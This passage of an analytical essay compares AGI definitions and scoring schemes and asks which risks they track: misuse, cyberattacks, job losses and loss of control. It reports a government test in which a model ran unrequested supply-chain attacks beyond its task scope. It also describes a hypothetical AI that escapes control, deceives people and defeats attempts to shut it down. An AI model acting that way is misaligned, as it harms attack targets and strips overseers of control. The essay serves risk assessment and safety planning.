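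Some of the missing points have little to do with danger. Keeping a musical beat, judging music and moving a mouse pointer quickly are worth one point each. A system that failed only these three would score 97% and would not be AGI, though it could still be dangerous. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who built a similar list, think some aspects of human cognition are likely to be irrelevant to artificial systems.

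Long-term memory matters more, but developers can partly work around its absence by giving a model a very long text to read, or by letting it search the web instead of recalling facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create a brittle illusion of generality, because long texts take a lot of computation to process and cannot hold weeks of accumulated experience. This is a fair objection to calling such a system AGI. But a workaround is as relevant to judging danger as the real ability, for as long as it works.

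It is also unclear how a grader should treat a model that keeps its own notes. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the definition leaves graders to choose the memory conditions, the weights and how to combine scores. Two graders could therefore differ by up to ten points on memory storage alone.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that adding up the points lets strong abilities make up for missing ones. A geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is zero if any score is zero. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which produces a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, and then averages over a range of means from lenient to strict. On this average, GPT-5 scores 24% instead of 58% (its total in an earlier version of the definition), and GPT-4 scores 7% instead of 27%.

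This correction makes the score less useful to a safety organisation, because the score depends even more on the weakest ability and could give less warning. Fourati simulates a successor to GPT-5 whose score for storing memories rises from 0% to 30%, with everything else unchanged. The ordinary average rises by three points, while the geometric mean rises from 16% to about 55%. An organisation that tracked the geometric mean might see little change for years and then a large increase after one technical advance.

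### Every occupation that is not mainly physical

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI by paid work instead of psychological tests, and sets a harder standard. The system has to meet all of these conditions:

- It is commercially available.
- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by how professionals performed in 2025.
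- It does so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

Fixing the comparison at 2025 is sensible because it stops the standard from rising as AI assistants improve. But the word "every", like the model Ferrari requirement in Metaculus's harder question, means that one weak ability can disqualify an AI. An AI that surpassed the best lawyers, programmers and biologists would not qualify if it were a mediocre school counsellor.

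The conditions on price and availability can also exclude dangerous systems. METR found that the recent acceleration at Anthropic came from unreleased models, which cannot meet the availability condition. An AI that could break into a company's network for $200,000 would fail the price condition if a specialist charged $20,000 for the same job, but a hostile government might readily pay the higher price.

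The institute asked its panel of experts when more than half of them would agree that such a system exists. A vote avoids the need to test hundreds of occupations, but its result depends on what the voters know and how they remember the wording. In a footnote to its post, the institute summarizes the standard differently, as beating top human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. This version requires a higher level of human performance to be beaten, but its requirement for occupations is looser.

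The panel's answers imply that abilities will stay uneven for a long time. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, twenty years before the median date for AGI. AI may reach that milestone even sooner. The experts' median forecast for the longest software task AI could complete at that success rate by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, while the survey was still open. An organisation that planned around 2050 would ignore two decades in which AI did more and more of the work of programmers, and probably of hackers too.

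### Critical at hacking, disputed as AGI

OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking under its Preparedness Framework. The 2025 version of the framework reserved that level for abilities such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Two days later Greg Brockman welcomed the world to the AGI era, and researchers began arguing about how general Astra was. They still have not agreed, but OpenAI's announcement had already given any safety organisation working on cyberattacks the information it needed.

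The rating is OpenAI's own, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found evidence consistent with it. It tested a pre-release version of Astra in simulated networks with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with software the target gets from someone else. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), nobody had asked for these attacks, and the targets were outside the scope of the task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs. Because the safeguards were off, the results are better evidence of what the model can do than of what customers could get it to do.

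Hendrycks and colleagues list kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including "pandemic AI", which can engineer new pathogens able to cause a pandemic, and "cyberwarfare AI", which can carry out complex attacks on infrastructure such as power grids.

Misuse depends mainly on an AI's strongest abilities because the person misusing it can supply the rest. Suppose an attack has four steps, and an AI succeeds at them 95%, 95%, 90% and 10% of the time. Working alone, it completes the attack about 8% of the time. If a criminal takes over the last step, say moving the stolen money, and succeeds at it 80% of the time, they complete the attack about 65% of the time.

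One outstanding ability does not always make an AI dangerous. If neither the AI nor its user can grow a virus in a laboratory, the AI's knowledge of genetics will not produce a pandemic. An organisation needs to know whether the AI is strong at what the likely attackers lack, which an average over ten abilities does not measure.

### Will the unevenness last?

Toner offers four reasons why AI may keep getting better while staying bad at some important things:

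- Developers can train a model intensively on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. A business strategy may take years to prove itself.
- Some work comes with all its context in text, as a program does. A colleague of hers who manages grants at Georgetown University has to use several awkward computer systems, know which guidance is out of date, and stay on good terms with the people who grant exceptions.
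- Some settings contain opponents who try to make the AI fail. A scientist's AI assistant faces no such opposition, while a military system does.
- Cognitive tasks often have a physical side. An experienced chemist can give advice by telephone, but the advice draws on decades of tinkering with equipment.

Her last reason complicates definitions that exclude physical work. The chemist's advice usually counts as a non-physical task because a person can give it remotely, but an AI may be unable to give it well without experience in a laboratory. Such tasks could delay agreement that AI has mastered every non-physical occupation.

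Toner thinks AI could remain uneven and still cause great disruption soon, and eventually surpass people at almost everything. She thinks people should pay more attention to the order in which abilities arrive. Her first reason suggests that hacking will be among the early ones, since success is easy to check. She also argues that unevenness makes it urgent to develop AI for safety research and for defence against cyberattacks and pandemics, because those uses may lag if people wait for better models.

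People who expect the gaps to close reply that once AI can do AI research, it can work on whatever it is still bad at. This is a strong argument, and Toner, who reports it, thinks it may be right. Measured gaps have also closed fast without full automation. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the two models, and Astra reached 62.7% with the Standard harness later the same year. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of the evidence, notes that several human advantages documented in 2023 and 2024 shrank or disappeared while the review was being written.

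In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expect ordinary research and engineering to close most of the remaining gaps. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, gives a 50% chance that a system will score at least 95% under that paper's definition by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A system that scores 95% could still have only half marks on one of the ten abilities.

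Neither side has decisive evidence. A large gain on one benchmark shows that a known weakness can disappear quickly, but researchers choose weaknesses to test partly because they can measure them. Nobody has a good benchmark for skills such as maintaining a good working relationship with a finance office. Automated research would have the same problem, because it also needs a way to tell whether a new model has improved.

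The dispute matters less for misuse than it seems to. If Khoja's median is right, a system will come close to meeting the definition about 28 months after OpenAI rated Astra Critical at hacking. An organisation that needs 18 months to change its plans could finish about ten months before then if it started when OpenAI gave the rating.

### Which risks need broad ability

The risk of losing control of an AI is the strongest reason to track general ability, because an AI acting against its developers' wishes has no human partner to cover its weaknesses. *A Definition of AGI* describes a "self-sustaining AI" that can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. Such a system would have to pay for computers, repair its own faults, outwit the people trying to shut it down, and remember for months what it was doing. GPT-5, which scored zero for storing memories, would have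 been badly handicapped. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose power is limited by its worst parts, and the comparison fits a system acting alone.

But even then, the AI does not need every human ability. It could hire or trick people into doing what it cannot, and many copies can divide the work, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. If the AI stayed inside its developer's data centre, the company would also supply its chips, electricity and memory tools. A dangerous loss of control could therefore come before an AI meets any definition of AGI that covers all tasks.

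General definitions therefore track some risks much better than others:

| Risk | What the AI has to be good at | How well an all-tasks definition tracks it |
|---|---|---|
| Mass job losses | Most paid tasks, at an affordable price | Well |
| An AI that escapes control and survives alone | Planning, memory, deception, hacking, getting money | Partly, and perhaps too late |
| Runaway AI research | Programming, choosing and interpreting experiments | Poorly |
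| Cyberattacks and engineered pandemics | Whatever the attacker lacks | Hardly at all |

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is a suitable trigger for responding to job losses for the same reasons that it is a poor one for misuse. Employers can only replace staff with a system that is sold at an acceptable price and does nearly all of a job. Even for job losses, the definition would be met late, since millions of people could lose their jobs before AI surpassed the best professionals in every occupation.

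An organisation worried about loss of control could still judge a system by its weakest ability, but count only the abilities that loss of control would require. A system trying to survive alone would need to find security flaws, write programs and run a project for months. The system in the invented profile scores 99, 97 and 10 on these, so its inability to manage long projects limits it. If that score began to rise quickly, the organisation should act, even if the system still could not plan a conference.
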